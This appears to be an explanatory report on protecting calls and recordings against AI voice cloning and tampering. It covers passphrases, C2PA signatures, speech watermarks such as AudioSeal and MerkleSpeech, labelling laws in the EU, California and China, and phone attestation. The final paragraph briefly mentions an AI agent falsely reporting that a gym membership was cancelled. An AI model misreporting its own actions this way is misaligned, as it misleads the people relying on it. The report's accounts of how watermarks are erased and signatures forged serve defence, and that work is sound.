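| AuthentiCall | Reveals that the number isn't Alice's | Yes | Only if the change happens between the two fingerprints |

The two methods that detect words changed in the network both check the content of the call, either packet by packet or through fingerprints. The other methods would give the same result whatever Alice said. Neither content check is reliable if the phone running it is also the one changing the words.

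Alice and Bob can instead compare the call with a recording made on a separate device. Alice could record herself on a laptop while she speaks, then send Bob the recording. If he plays it on his own laptop and hears a different number from the one he heard on the call, one of the phones or the network has changed it. For an account number, though, typing it on the laptop and sending it as text is much easier.

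### What families can do now

Calling back is the best check against a stranger with a cloned voice. If a caller who sounds like Alice says she has had an accident and needs money, Bob should hang up and call the number he already has for her. Mittal and colleagues think that calling back, staying calm and asking personal questions are often enough to stop such scams. They designed PITCH mainly for banks and other organisations whose call centres can't take these steps for millions of calls a day.

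The caller will probably give a reason Bob can't call back, such as that the phone is broken or a police officer is about to take it. Bob should still try Alice's usual number, and then someone who is likely to be with her. If nobody answers, he still hasn't confirmed the story. This is the hardest case because the accident could be real. It helps if the family has already agreed on a second person to call.

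If Bob suspects his phone, he should call from a borrowed one and take the number from a written list or an old letter, because software controlling his phone could have changed his contacts.

Families can also agree on a phrase that a caller must say before anyone sends money. This costs nothing and works on any phone, including a landline. The phrase should be something nobody could guess or find online, which rules out pets' names and birthdays. It is best to agree on it in person and practise it once, because people forget such things when they are frightened.

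A phrase is weaker than CallShield's response because it stays the same from call to call, so anyone who overhears it can use it, including software listening on one of the phones. A criminal might also call Alice first, in Bob's voice, and ask her to remind him of the phrase. The family can prevent this with a rule that the person asking for help has to say the phrase, and nobody gives it to a caller who asks for it. After using the phrase in a real emergency, the family should choose a new one the next time they meet.

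If Alice's phone is at fault, calling back or using a phrase would not protect Bob from a changed account number, so they should still confirm the number on other devices before he pays.

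## Signing a recording so that later changes show

AuthentiCall can compare the speech at both ends of a call because both phones are connected. Bob can't make that comparison for a voice message that reached him through a cousin and two group chats, so any protection has to come with the recording. The usual method is to attach a digital signature when someone makes or publishes the recording. If the recording is changed later, it no longer matches the signature.

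### A signed history inside the file

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google and Sony. *Provenance* means a checkable record of where content came from and what people did to it. C2PA (2025) applies the term to images, videos, audio recordings and documents, and calls the record attached to a file a *Content Credential*.

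A Content Credential contains a hash of the recording and a list of statements, such as which device made the recording and which program trimmed it. The device or program signs both, and a certificate identifies the signer. If the nurse's clinic publishes her message about the white tablets as a signed recording, nobody can cut out "not" without creating a mismatch between the recording and the hash. An honest editor can use a program that supports the standard and adds a signed entry for each edit.

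A forger can remove the credential, leaving an ordinary file that the patient would find suspicious only if the clinic had said that it signs all its messages. The forger can instead sign the altered file under another name, so the patient needs to check who signed it as well as whether the signature is valid. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the validity check covers only whether the credential's statements belong to the file and have not been tampered with.

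### What users see and which devices sign

In Google Messages on Android, a user can press and hold a photo, video or audio file, tap "Info" and look for "How this was made". This shows the file's origin and edits, but not whether the content is real or fake (Sood, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, 2026). A file without credentials shows no history. Since 2024, YouTube has labelled some videos "Captured with a camera" (PetaPixel, *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future*, 2024).

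Most devices that support signing sign photos. The first was Leica's M11-P camera, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAI Symposium 2023*. Google's Pixel 10 phones sign photos taken with their built-in camera app, and Google announced in May 2026 that signing for video would reach the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 within weeks (FutureFive's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026)). Canon charges for signing on two professional cameras, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II.

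Sony opened its checking service to individual photographers on December 2, 2026. The licence that lets a camera sign images costs $24.99 a year in the US, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that the service covers only still images. Sony launched a professional video camera with C2PA support in 2025, according to Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026).

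The standard covers sound, and C2PA (2026) added another audio format, OGG Vorbis, in version 2.3. But no widely sold audio recorder seems to sign what it records. Someone who needs a signed recording of a conversation could film it with a supported phone, since the hash should cover the soundtrack as well as the picture. A publisher can also sign an audio file on a computer after the recording is made.

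Version 2.3 also covers live video. Kirk Haller describes a demonstration in which software splits a stream into segments of a few seconds and signs a message about the exact picture and sound data in each one. The viewer's player checks each segment as it arrives and shows "pass" or "fail", so it can detect segments that have been changed or put in the wrong order. This suits broadcasters, but it doesn't protect ordinary phone calls because neither phone attaches these signed messages.

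When someone gives a public speech, people in the audience record it on phones that the speaker doesn't control. *Is this my president speaking?* presents TalkLock, a research system intended to let the speaker protect the speech anyway.

### One missing word and one compressed file

*SpeechVerifier* (Yao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why sound is hard to protect with a 20-second speech in which someone changes "do not" to "do". The edit affects about 0.2 seconds, or 1% of the speech, and software that compares the overall sound finds the two versions more than 99% similar. Harmless processing can change the sound more than that, so no similarity threshold separates harmless copies from altered ones.

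A hash has the opposite problem because harmless compression, as in phone calls, changes it completely. Bob therefore couldn't tell from a mismatch whether anyone had altered the words.

Content Credentials share this weakness. As Ono explains in *MERKLESPEECH* (2026), their hashes generally stop matching when a platform re-encodes a file, unless someone signs the new version. Social media platforms may also remove the credential. If Alice expects Bob to check a recording, she should send the original file as an attachment, because many apps compress voice messages but not attached documents.

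### A fingerprint hidden in the speech

Like AuthentiCall, SpeechVerifier uses a speech fingerprint, but it hides the fingerprint in the recording as a watermark. The listener needs neither the original recording nor a connection to the speaker's phone.

Before publication, the software calculates a 256-bit fingerprint of the whole recording. It then cuts the recording into 16 pieces and hides 16 bits of the fingerprint in each. The listener's software reads the hidden fingerprint, calculates a new one from the sound, and accepts the recording if the two differ in no more than 42 bits. Two unrelated fingerprints would differ in about 128 bits, so a recording is very unlikely to pass by chance.

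Yao and colleagues trained a neural network on 5,000 recordings and altered copies of them, so that the fingerprint would react more to changes in the words than to compression. The training rewarded similar fingerprints for a recording and its compressed copy, and different ones for a recording and a copy with a word removed or replaced. The network also averages the sound over stretches of several lengths, from roughly a single speech sound to a phrase. Without this averaging, the software accepted 12% of the altered recordings and rejected about a quarter of the harmless copies.

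The full system did far better. On 500 recordings from the collection that supplied its training data, it accepted essentially all the harmless copies and rejected essentially all the altered ones. On 500 audiobook recordings from a different collection, it accepted 99% of the harmless copies and rejected 98% of the altered ones. These results are much better than most detectors achieve on unfamiliar recordings.

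The tests were easier than the "do not" example, however, because the smallest edits changed about 10% of a recording. In a 20-second speech, that would be two seconds, not 0.2. Yao and colleagues therefore haven't shown that SpeechVerifier would catch the edit they use to explain why it is needed. Their compression test used MP3 at 128,000 bits per second, which degrades audio less than a phone call does, and their noise suppression only muted quiet moments. A noise remover that rebuilds speech could damage both the watermark and the fingerprint.

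They also acknowledge that the software can't show which part of a recording has changed and that it needs at least two seconds of speech. They tested mainly clean recordings in English.

### Marking an altered recording again

A forger could remove "not" from the clinic's recording and run SpeechVerifier on the result as if it were a new message. The software would calculate a fingerprint of the altered speech and hide it in the recording as a watermark. If this watermark cleanly replaced the old one, the hidden fingerprint would match the altered speech, and the patient's software would accept the message.

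Yao and colleagues didn't test whether a forger could change the speech and then watermark the recording again. Traces of the old watermark might interfere with the new one, but the design uses AudioSeal, a publicly available watermarking model, and no secret key, so nothing in it prevents the forger from trying. A match would show at most that the speech hadn't changed since someone last marked it, and the patient wouldn't know whether that was the clinic or the forger.

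The clinic could solve this by signing the fingerprint, because the forger could calculate a new fingerprint but couldn't sign it in the clinic's name. However, the signature is hard to fit in the recording. A common type, Ed25519, takes 512 bits, twice as many as SpeechVerifier hides in an entire recording.

### One signature for many short pieces

Ono's system, MerkleSpeech, keeps the signature online and hides only a reference to it in the speech. The publisher's software cuts the recording into two-second pieces and hides a watermark in each one, containing an identifier for the recording and the number of the piece. It then calculates a fingerprint of each piece, hashes each fingerprint, and combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, forming a structure called a *Merkle tree*. The publisher signs this last hash.

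Suppose the clinic publishes an eight-second message, which makes four pieces. Real hashes have 256 bits, but two-digit codes are enough to show the method. The pieces have the codes 12, 47, 58 and 30. To combine two codes, the software triples the left one, adds the right one, and keeps the last two digits:

- 12 and 47 give 3 × 12 + 47 = 83
- 58 and 30 give 3 × 58 + 30 = 204, which becomes 04
- 83 and 04 give 3 × 83 + 4 = 253, which becomes 53

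The clinic signs 53 and puts the other codes online. Someone then replaces the third piece with speech that has the code 61. The patient's software calculates each piece's code from the sound, downloads the other codes it needs, and uses them all to calculate the final number step by step.

| Piece | Code from the sound | Downloaded codes | Final number | Matches the signed 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
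| 1 | 12 | 47, 04 | 53 | Yes |
| 2 | 47 | 12, 04 | 53 | Yes |
| 3 | 61 | 30, 83 | 62 | No |
| 4 | 30 | 58, 83 | 53 | Yes |

The patient now knows that the change is between the fourth and sixth seconds and can still rely on the rest. With codes this simple, a forger could easily find other numbers that lead to 53, but with a real hash this is practically impossible. The tree also saves data, because the software needs to download only 11 hashes to check any one of the 1,800 pieces in an hour of speech.

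Because every piece carries its number, the software can also detect when a piece is missing or out of order. This helps with deletions, which leave a detector little to examine. The software located every edit Ono tested, as Ono says it should by design, but all of those edits fell exactly on the boundaries between pieces. A forger who wants to remove "not" would cut a quarter of a second from the middle of a piece, which would shift all the later speech earlier.

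### Checking the source and checking the words

MerkleSpeech offers two levels of assurance. The source check passes if the software can read the watermark and find a record with a valid signature, which shows the patient that the clinic issued this piece. The exact check also requires the fingerprint to match the one the clinic signed.

On unprocessed recordings, 694 of 695 pieces passed both checks. None of 1.5 million samples of unmarked speech passed either. Ono then processed 90 marked pieces in several ways:

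| Processing | Passed the source check | Passed the exact check |
|---|---|---|
| Slight clipping of the loudest sounds | 100% | 100% |
| Resampling to a lower rate and back | 100% | 0% |
| Light noise (30 dB below the speech) | 100% | 0% |
| Filtering to the range of a traditional phone line | 86% | 0% |
| Moderate noise (20 dB below) | 61% | 0% |
| Strong noise (10 dB below) | 0% | 0% |
| Echo, as in a small room | 0% | 0% |

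As Ono intended, the exact check failed after almost any processing. A piece that passes only the source check has changed since the clinic signed it, which Ono considers useful to know. But the patient still has much the same problem as with an ordinary hash, because a short edit could leave enough of the watermark to pass the source check, giving the same result as harmless resampling.

Ono suggests replacing the strict fingerprint with a more tolerant one, like SpeechVerifier's. The exact check might then still work after compression, but it would also be more likely to miss a small edit. For now, the patient could probably use MerkleSpeech to find out who issued a forwarded message more often than to find out whether its words are intact.

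The source check also depends on keeping the watermark's key secret. Someone who obtained the key could hide the clinic's identifier in altered speech, which would then pass the source check but fail the exact check. Because the key must stay secret, the patient needs a decoder or a service from the clinic to read the watermark.

The watermark has to be louder to survive more noise. At the faintest setting, no pieces passed the source check after moderate noise. At the strongest, 94% passed, but the watermark had about an eighth of the power of the speech, so people would probably hear it. Ono reports no listening test and leaves neural-network compression, which other researchers have found especially damaging to watermarks, for future work. Someone might also remove the watermark deliberately.

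### Between the microphone and the signature

C2PA, SpeechVerifier and MerkleSpeech can reveal only changes made after the software signs or marks a recording, so they miss a noise remover's earlier mistakes. A faulty or compromised device may also sign something that its microphone or camera never picked up.

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photos under the C2PA standard, to help people confirm that images were authentic. A photographer, Adam Horshack, soon found that he could make the camera put a genuine signature on a picture from another camera. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that he didn't have to break the cryptography to do this.

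Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces an email in which Nikon gave users its own account. The company said it had confirmed a "technical issue" on September 4 and suspended the service. It said it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that the credentials on the photos were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". This also affected photos by customers who had used the camera honestly, because a signature on a real photo looked no different from one on a forgery.

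Withdrawing the certificates did not immediately stop forged pictures from passing verification. By then, Horshack had got his camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available verification tools didn't check for withdrawn certificates unless the user changed a setting. When Horshack made the tools check, his images failed. Most people who check a photo would not know about the setting. Nikon's service was still off in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

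The weakness affects more than one manufacturer. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) shows an AI-generated image with a valid signature from Google's Pixel camera app, which relies on attestation and has C2PA's highest security rating.

Signing earlier leaves fewer steps at which software can interfere. Apple's iPhone 18 Pro has a photo mode, separate from C2PA, that signs the image data at the sensor. But critics quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) point out that someone can still photograph a screen. Sony tries to prevent this by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional.

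A microphone that signed its own recordings would have a similar problem. If someone played a cloned voice to it through a loudspeaker, the signature would be valid because the microphone really had picked up that sound. Someone could also give an old message a new date by playing it to the microphone. Even without this trick, the date may be wrong if the device relies on its own clock, as Canon warns that its cameras do.

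## Watermarks and the laws that require them

Signatures help honest people prove that a recording is theirs, but a fraudster won't sign a fake. A watermark is a signal that speech-generating software hides in the artificial speech it produces, so that a detector can recognise the speech as artificial. The signal is part of the sound, so it can survive when a messaging app strips a signature from the file. The EU has required many companies to mark artificial audio since August 2026, and California and China have similar rules.

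### Training a mark and its detector together

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced AudioSeal, a watermarking system that other researchers now use as a standard of comparison. It consists of two neural networks. The embedder takes a recording and produces a much quieter sound of the same length, which the software adds to the recording. The detector scores each 16,000th of a second of a recording from 0 (no watermark) to 1 (watermark).

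The researchers trained the two networks together. The embedder marked a second of speech, the software distorted the result, and the detector scored it. The training rewarded marks that the detector could find and a listener could not hear. People barely notice a quiet sound underneath a louder one of the same pitch, so the training pushed the mark towards places where the speech would cover it. In a listening test, marked recordings scored 77 out of 100 for quality, compared with 80 for the originals.

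The distortions included noise, echo, filtering and MP3 compression. The software more often used the ones that the detector handled worst. It also replaced parts of the marked speech with the unmarked original, silence or another recording, so the detector had to learn where a mark begins and ends.

This helps with partially edited audio. Suppose someone changes one digit in Alice's 30-second voice message with a tool that marks only the speech it generates. AudioSeal judges a whole recording by its average score, so it would miss such a short change, as other detectors often do. But the individual scores would jump to 1 during the changed digit, and software that displayed them could show Bob which part to ask about.

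AudioSeal can also hide a 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 different values. That is enough to identify the model that produced the speech but far too few to give every recording its own number.

### What a detector's answer tells the user

If Bob's detector finds a mark in Alice's message, a tool that adds such marks has probably processed it. A fraudster may have used the tool, or Alice may have used it to translate her message or to speak for her when she had lost her voice. The mark doesn't show whether the content is true. It also doesn't prove that the speech is artificial, because anyone can download AudioSeal and mark a genuine recording to discredit it.

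If the detector finds nothing, the message may be real. But the tool may not add marks, the mark may not have survived, or Bob's detector may look for a different company's mark. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that the message is artificial. If half of all artificial messages come from tools that add marks, and half of those marks survive, the detector will find a quarter of the artificial messages. A blank result then lowers his estimate only to

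(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

If he suspects a careful forger, a blank result shows nothing, because such a person would choose a tool that doesn't add marks.

### Compression that erases the mark

MP3 compression removes some detail from a recording but keeps most of the sound wave. A *neural codec* turns speech into a compact code and then generates new speech from that code. Its designers train it to keep what listeners notice, so it may drop a watermark, which is designed to be inaudible.

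Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, compared AudioSeal with a new model on 1,000 recordings. The new model had practised on two neural codecs during training, both of them among the four newer ones in this table:

| Processing | AudioSeal marks found | New model's marks found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.8% |
| MP3 at 32,000 bits per second | 100% | 87.2% |
| EnCodec, an older neural codec, at 6,000 bits per second | 62.7% | 97.9% |
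| One of four newer neural codecs | 0.9–2.2% | 62.6–83.6% |
| Three neural codecs in a row | 1.8% | 21.9% |
| Room echo | 81.7% | 25.4% |

The false positive rate was 1%, so a detector would report about 1% of the marks as present even if none had survived. The newer codecs therefore removed practically all of AudioSeal's marks. The new model did much better with those codecs but worse with echo, which is common in ordinary recordings.

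*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger, 2026) reports a similar result for its own design, DeltaMark. After four passes through EnCodec, the detector still found 89.3% of DeltaMark's marks, compared with 11.2% of AudioSeal's. One codec that DeltaMark had not been trained on reduced its detection rate to 6.9%. With added white noise, the detector also flagged 15.1% of unmarked recordings. These false positives are a serious fault, because Bob can learn much only when the detector reports a mark.

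Developers can make a watermark more robust, but often with a trade-off. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra training raised the share of hidden bits that survived compression by EnCodec from 78.8% to 97.1%, but an automatic sound-quality score fell from 3.73 to 3.43.

These failures won't affect every voice message. In all of Juvela's tests, AudioSeal's mark survived Opus, a conventional codec common in internet calls. But noise removal with neural networks can also erase marks, so a phone that cleans up a call may delete the evidence that the voice is artificial. People can also remove marks on purpose.

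### What Article 50 requires in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer AI systems for generating or manipulating audio to mark the output in a form that software can read. They must also give people who encounter the output a way to detect the mark. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2026), this applies even when the audio is mixed with human-made material, so a real recording with one artificial word can fall under the rule.

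People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty. If they make a deep fake, meaning realistic AI content that could falsely appear authentic, they must disclose this in a way that people notice without special software, so a hidden watermark is not enough. Private users don't have this duty, even when they post a deep fake on social media, but the tool they use must still add its hidden mark. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

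The marking duty does not apply to standard editing, or to systems that don't substantially alter the material they receive or its meaning. The guidelines give examples:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Noise removal that doesn't change the meaning | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |
| Technical compression | Summaries of text |
| AI translations of text | Rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning |
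| Transcripts of conversations | Removing a person from a video in a way that changes its meaning |

The law firm Covington described an earlier draft of the guidelines as requiring a mark on AI translations, but the final version exempts translated text. The exemption for transcripts also seems too generous, because it relies on transcripts preserving the speaker's meaning, and Whisper sometimes added whole sentences that nobody had spoken.

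The rule mostly doesn't cover altered numbers on a screen. The guidelines exclude sensor readings that AI has not altered, and they also exclude short sequences of numbers. A fridge app that shows a false 4 °C would therefore probably need no mark, even if the medicine inside spoiled as a result.

### The dates and the code of practice

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that a July amendment gave systems already on the market until December 2 to add marks, while newer systems had to comply immediately. The grace period is now over, but audio generated before August 2 does not need a mark, so older voice clones can keep circulating unmarked.

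A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), the code calls for at least two methods in most cases because no single method is reliable enough. For audio, these are an inaudible watermark and a signed, dated record in the file's metadata, similar to a Content Credential. The watermark may remain even if a platform removes the metadata.

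The code exempts text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, from watermarking. A summary as short as the false BBC alert about Luigi Mangione would therefore need no watermark.

By November 18, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Apple and Samsung were not on the list, but they may comply with the law in other ways. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) names Apple, OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs among Google's partners on transparency. Such cooperation matters because Bob can't be expected to try every company's detector. The guidelines let companies use their own detectors only until a common standard exists, and only if those detectors work with those of other companies.

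### California's rules for generators, platforms and recorders

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. A second law, AB 853, expanded it in 2025 and moved its start to August 2026. Together they set three dates:

| From | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Makers of generative AI systems with more than one million monthly users | Hide a mark in generated images, video and audio; offer users an optional label that people can perceive; provide a free detection tool |
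| January 1, 2027 | Large social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines | Let users inspect provenance data in a standard format; don't knowingly remove it |
| January 1, 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders | Let users include the maker, device and time in what they record, with this switched on by default |

The hidden mark has to give the company, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. AudioSeal's 16 bits can't hold all these details, but the law also accepts a link to a website that has them. The law requires them only as far as is technically feasible and reasonable. A company that breaks the rules faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

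The legal requirement for recording devices could make a real difference for audio, since hardly any audio recorders now sign what they record. But it only requires them to state which device made a recording and when. A phone could correctly record its model and the time even if its noise-removal software had changed the spoken word "white" to "blue".

### China's audible and hidden labels

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require a label that people can notice on certain kinds of content, including artificial and imitated voices. For audio, the label can be a notice in the app, or a spoken notice or pattern of sounds at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between. The accompanying national standard uses the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code (short, long, short, short), so a listener who knows the pattern can recognize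 the label without a detector.

Services must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the company and the content. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check the metadata of users' posts and display a notice if it shows that AI generated the content. They must also add a warning when they find other signs of AI.

A company may provide a file without the noticeable label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The company must keep a record for at least six months. That record could help investigators trace a fake, but the person who hears the fake would have no warning.

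### A phone that translates in the caller's own voice

Suppose Alice's phone translates her German into English and speaks it in a copy of her voice, as Google's Voice Translate does. In the EU, the guidelines require a mark on realistic speech in a specific person's voice, even though there is an exemption for translated text.

The phone's maker might rely on another exemption, which covers content that people consume immediately and nobody records or stores. Such content may go unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible and those exposed know that AI is involved. Voice Translate announces itself at the start of the call and Google stores no audio, so the remaining question is whether marking is feasible. CallShield hid a signal in speech on a simulated phone line, which suggests that marking a live call is possible. The guidelines give video games and virtual reality as examples of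 this exemption but don't mention phone calls, so it is unclear whether the exemption applies. It is safer to assume that the maker should add the mark if it can.

It is unclear under California's law whether speech in a live call counts as "content" that needs a hidden mark, and whether the threshold of one million users applies to the translation feature or to a larger AI system that includes it. In China, a copied voice would normally need a noticeable label, and a spoken announcement at the start should meet that requirement. The hidden label is harder to apply because it belongs in a file's metadata, and a live call may never produce a file.

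The announcement is more useful to Bob than the hidden mark. If he answers on an old landline phone, he has no detector. Even with one, he would only learn what he had already heard in the announcement.

### Earphones that remove a sound

Suppose Bob's earphones use AI to remove a barking dog from what he hears. The EU requires no mark if this makes speech clearer without changing the meaning. It is less clear whether a mark is required if the earphones remove an important sound, such as an alarm or a person shouting "Stop!" The guidelines treat removing a person from a video as a substantial change when it alters the meaning, but they give no similar example for sound.

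The exemption for live content might still apply, because Bob switched the feature on and nobody stores the sound. It would not apply if the earphones recorded the conversation and he later sent the file to Alice. The guidelines also don't cover a noise remover that is meant to leave the words alone but changes one by mistake. A company could argue that the product performs standard editing, but the sentence Bob heard has a different meaning from the one spoken.

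California's law requires a hidden mark in audio that a system has "created", while the optional label also covers audio it has "altered". Filtering out a bark looks like an alteration, but a generative noise remover that rebuilds all the speech arguably creates new audio. The law doesn't define the difference. From 2028, the duty on recording devices may also apply to earphones that can record by themselves.

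China's rules target online services that generate or synthesise content. A simple filter inside the earphones seems to fall outside them, but it is unclear whether rebuilt speech would too.

None of these laws clearly requires the earphones to tell Bob what they removed. A log of removed sounds in the app would help him more than a watermark, because he could see that an alarm had gone off.

### Whether dishonest people will comply

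The European Commission wants marks to reduce impersonation and fraud and help people decide what to trust. Marks also have a technical advantage over ordinary detection. A watermark detector looks for a deliberately added signal, so a more natural voice doesn't by itself make the mark harder to find.

People who mean to deceive can use tools that don't add watermarks. The EU rule covers free and open-source AI systems, but a person who has the code can often switch off the step that adds the mark. A criminal who sells voice-cloning software to other criminals is unlikely to include one. Lee's program, which changed the account number in a phone call, was custom-built from separate models, and its maker could have chosen ones without watermarks.

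Supporters can reply that the duty falls on the toolmaker, so marking can work without the user's cooperation. Many people who make fakes have no special skills and will use whatever product is convenient. If mainstream products mark their output, these people must find another tool or risk detection. California also tries to make tools that don't mark their output harder to get. From 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly provide generative systems that omit the required marks.

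The reply is convincing in the case of a teenager who clones a head teacher's voice with a popular app, but much weaker for an organised gang, which can spread the cost of better software over thousands of calls. We don't know how many voice scams each group carries out, so it is hard to predict how much fraud these laws will prevent.

They could also do some harm. If Bob gets used to seeing marks on artificial speech, he may trust an unmarked fake more than he does now. And if every harmlessly corrected podcast carries a mark, he may stop paying attention to marks. European media associations raised a related concern in ACT's *Joint Letter on AI Transparency and Labelling Guidelines* (2026), warning that parts of the draft guidelines could prove "technically unworkable and ultimately counterproductive".

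The exemptions for minor editing reduce the risk of too many marks. To reduce the risk of false trust, companies should display "No known watermark found" when a detector finds nothing, not "Real" or "Not AI".

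## Checking the software a device is running

If an intruder controls Bob's phone, any program on it that looks for watermarks, checks signatures or compares speech fingerprints may display a reassuring but false result. *Attestation* gives Bob evidence from a secure chip, which is separate from the phone's ordinary software and harder to take over. The chip signs a statement about which operating system the phone started.

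### One phone checks another

GrapheneOS, a project that develops a security-focused version of Android, makes an app called Auditor for this purpose. Bob needs two devices. The one he wants to check must be one of 21 Pixel models, from the Pixel 6 to the Pixel 10a. The other can be any Android phone with a camera and Android 13 or later. GrapheneOS's *Tutorial* describes the procedure:

1. The second phone displays a QR code containing a random number.
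2. Bob's phone scans the code, and its secure chip signs the number together with a record of the software that started.
3. Bob's phone displays the signed record as another QR code.
4. The second phone scans that code, checks the record and displays the result.

GrapheneOS's *About* explains that the record comes from a series of checks the phone runs when it starts. Hardware that nobody can rewrite begins the checks, which cover the whole operating system. The record includes the outcome, the operating system's version, the key used to approve it, and a hash of everything the phone checked. If someone has altered the sound driver, the hash will be different.

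The first time Bob does this, the two phones *pair*. The chip in his phone creates a key that it keeps, and the second phone stores what it needs to recognise that key. In later checks, the second phone confirms that the same chip is answering and that nobody has installed an older version of the system, which might bring back a flaw that an update had fixed.

Without pairing, an intruder could forward the random number to a clean phone of the same model and have Bob's phone display the clean phone's answer. The attack fails after pairing because the clean phone has a different key. It could still work during pairing, so Bob should pair the phones when his is new.

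### A new number and a second screen

As with CallShield's challenge, the number must be new each time, or an intruder could reuse an old answer. If someone replaces the operating system on Bob's phone on Tuesday, the record the chip signed on Monday won't match Wednesday's number. The chip can sign Wednesday's number only together with a record of the replacement system.

The number also has to be unpredictable, or the intruder could collect the signature in advance. GrapheneOS publishes genuine signed records as samples for developers. According to its description, copied on Ecosyste.ms, the phones signed the word "sample" instead of the usual random number, so nobody can use these records to pass a real check.

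Bob must read the result on the second phone because an intruder can display a fake green tick on the first. Bybit's signers had a similar problem when they relied on the altered web page. GrapheneOS also runs a website that checks a phone on a schedule and sends an email if no valid record arrives in time. Bob should read that email on another device too, since an intruder on his phone could delete it.

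### Public lists of released software

Auditor can show that Bob's phone runs a system signed with Google's key, but not that other customers have the same system. Someone who stole the key, or a dishonest employee, could sign a version made only for Bob. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) introduced a public log of official Pixel systems to expose such versions.

Each entry gives the name and hash of one release. The log is a Merkle tree, the structure that MerkleSpeech uses for pieces of a recording. This lets a program confirm that an entry is in the log by downloading a few other hashes. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, outsiders continually check that each new state of the log still contains all the old entries. Without these checks, Google could show Bob a log that lists his special version and show everyone else a log without it.

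Even Google can't quietly correct a mistake in the log for its apps. In December 2025 it accidentally added an internal test package, and Google's *Errata* confirms that the entry will stay there permanently.

That newer log covers Google's own Android apps released after May 1, 2026, and parts of the operating system that Google updates separately. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* argues that a signature shows only where software came from, while the log shows that the company meant to release it.

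Suppose someone makes a version of Google's phone app that changes account numbers, and signs it with Google's real key. If they leave it out of the public log, checking a phone that runs it can reveal the omission. If they add it, anyone watching the log can see an entry that matches no known release.

This protects a crowd better than a single target. Suppose one owner in a thousand runs the check. If 5,000 people receive the unlisted version, the chance that at least one of them notices is

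1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If only Bob receives it, the chance is 0.1%, unless he has a particular reason to check.

Few people will run this check, because it requires a computer, several programming tools and a phone setting meant for developers. In the simplest version, the computer gets the hash from the phone's operating system, and a compromised system could supply the hash of an official release instead of its own, so the hash in the secure chip's signed record is a better one to look up.

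### Apple's AI servers

Apple's devices automatically check the software on the company's servers before sending them a difficult AI request. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the 2024 design. Each server attests to the software it is running, and the iPhone compares this attestation with a public log. The iPhone then encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it. The user doesn't have to do anything but still relies on the iPhone to make the comparison correctly.

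Apple also publishes the software itself, so researchers can examine it and run it on their own computers. It may publish a version up to 90 days after that version enters the log, so people could use a faulty version for weeks before an outsider sees it.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced the system's extension to Google's data centres. Attestation there relies on secure hardware from at least two independent companies for components that could leak users' data, so one dishonest supplier should not be able to fake it alone. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

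Apple built these protections for privacy, but they also make the AI model harder to swap. The model files have the same protection against changes as the program code, so an intruder should not be able to install a model that slants its answers, though the approved model can still be wrong. Bob's iPhone checks the server before it sends his question, but if he copies the answer into a message to Alice, she receives ordinary text with no proof of which model wrote it.

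### Misleading results from approved software

Attestation checks whether a device's software matches the version its maker approved, so it can't expose a fault in that version. The iPhones that displayed the false BBC alert about Luigi Mangione would have passed, because they were running a feature that Apple had released. A phone whose official noise remover turns "white" into "blue" would pass too.

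Identical software can behave differently for different users, so a public log doesn't solve this either. The altered Safe{Wallet} page went to every visitor but changed transactions only for Bybit. Someone could hide a similar condition in an official update. Researchers might find it by examining the published software, but the log would show only that everyone received the same file.

An app can also mislead Bob on a phone whose operating system hasn't been tampered with. FakeCall doesn't need to replace Android, because its victims install it and agree to make it their default phone app. An AI agent can falsely report that a gym membership has been cancelled without changing the operating system.

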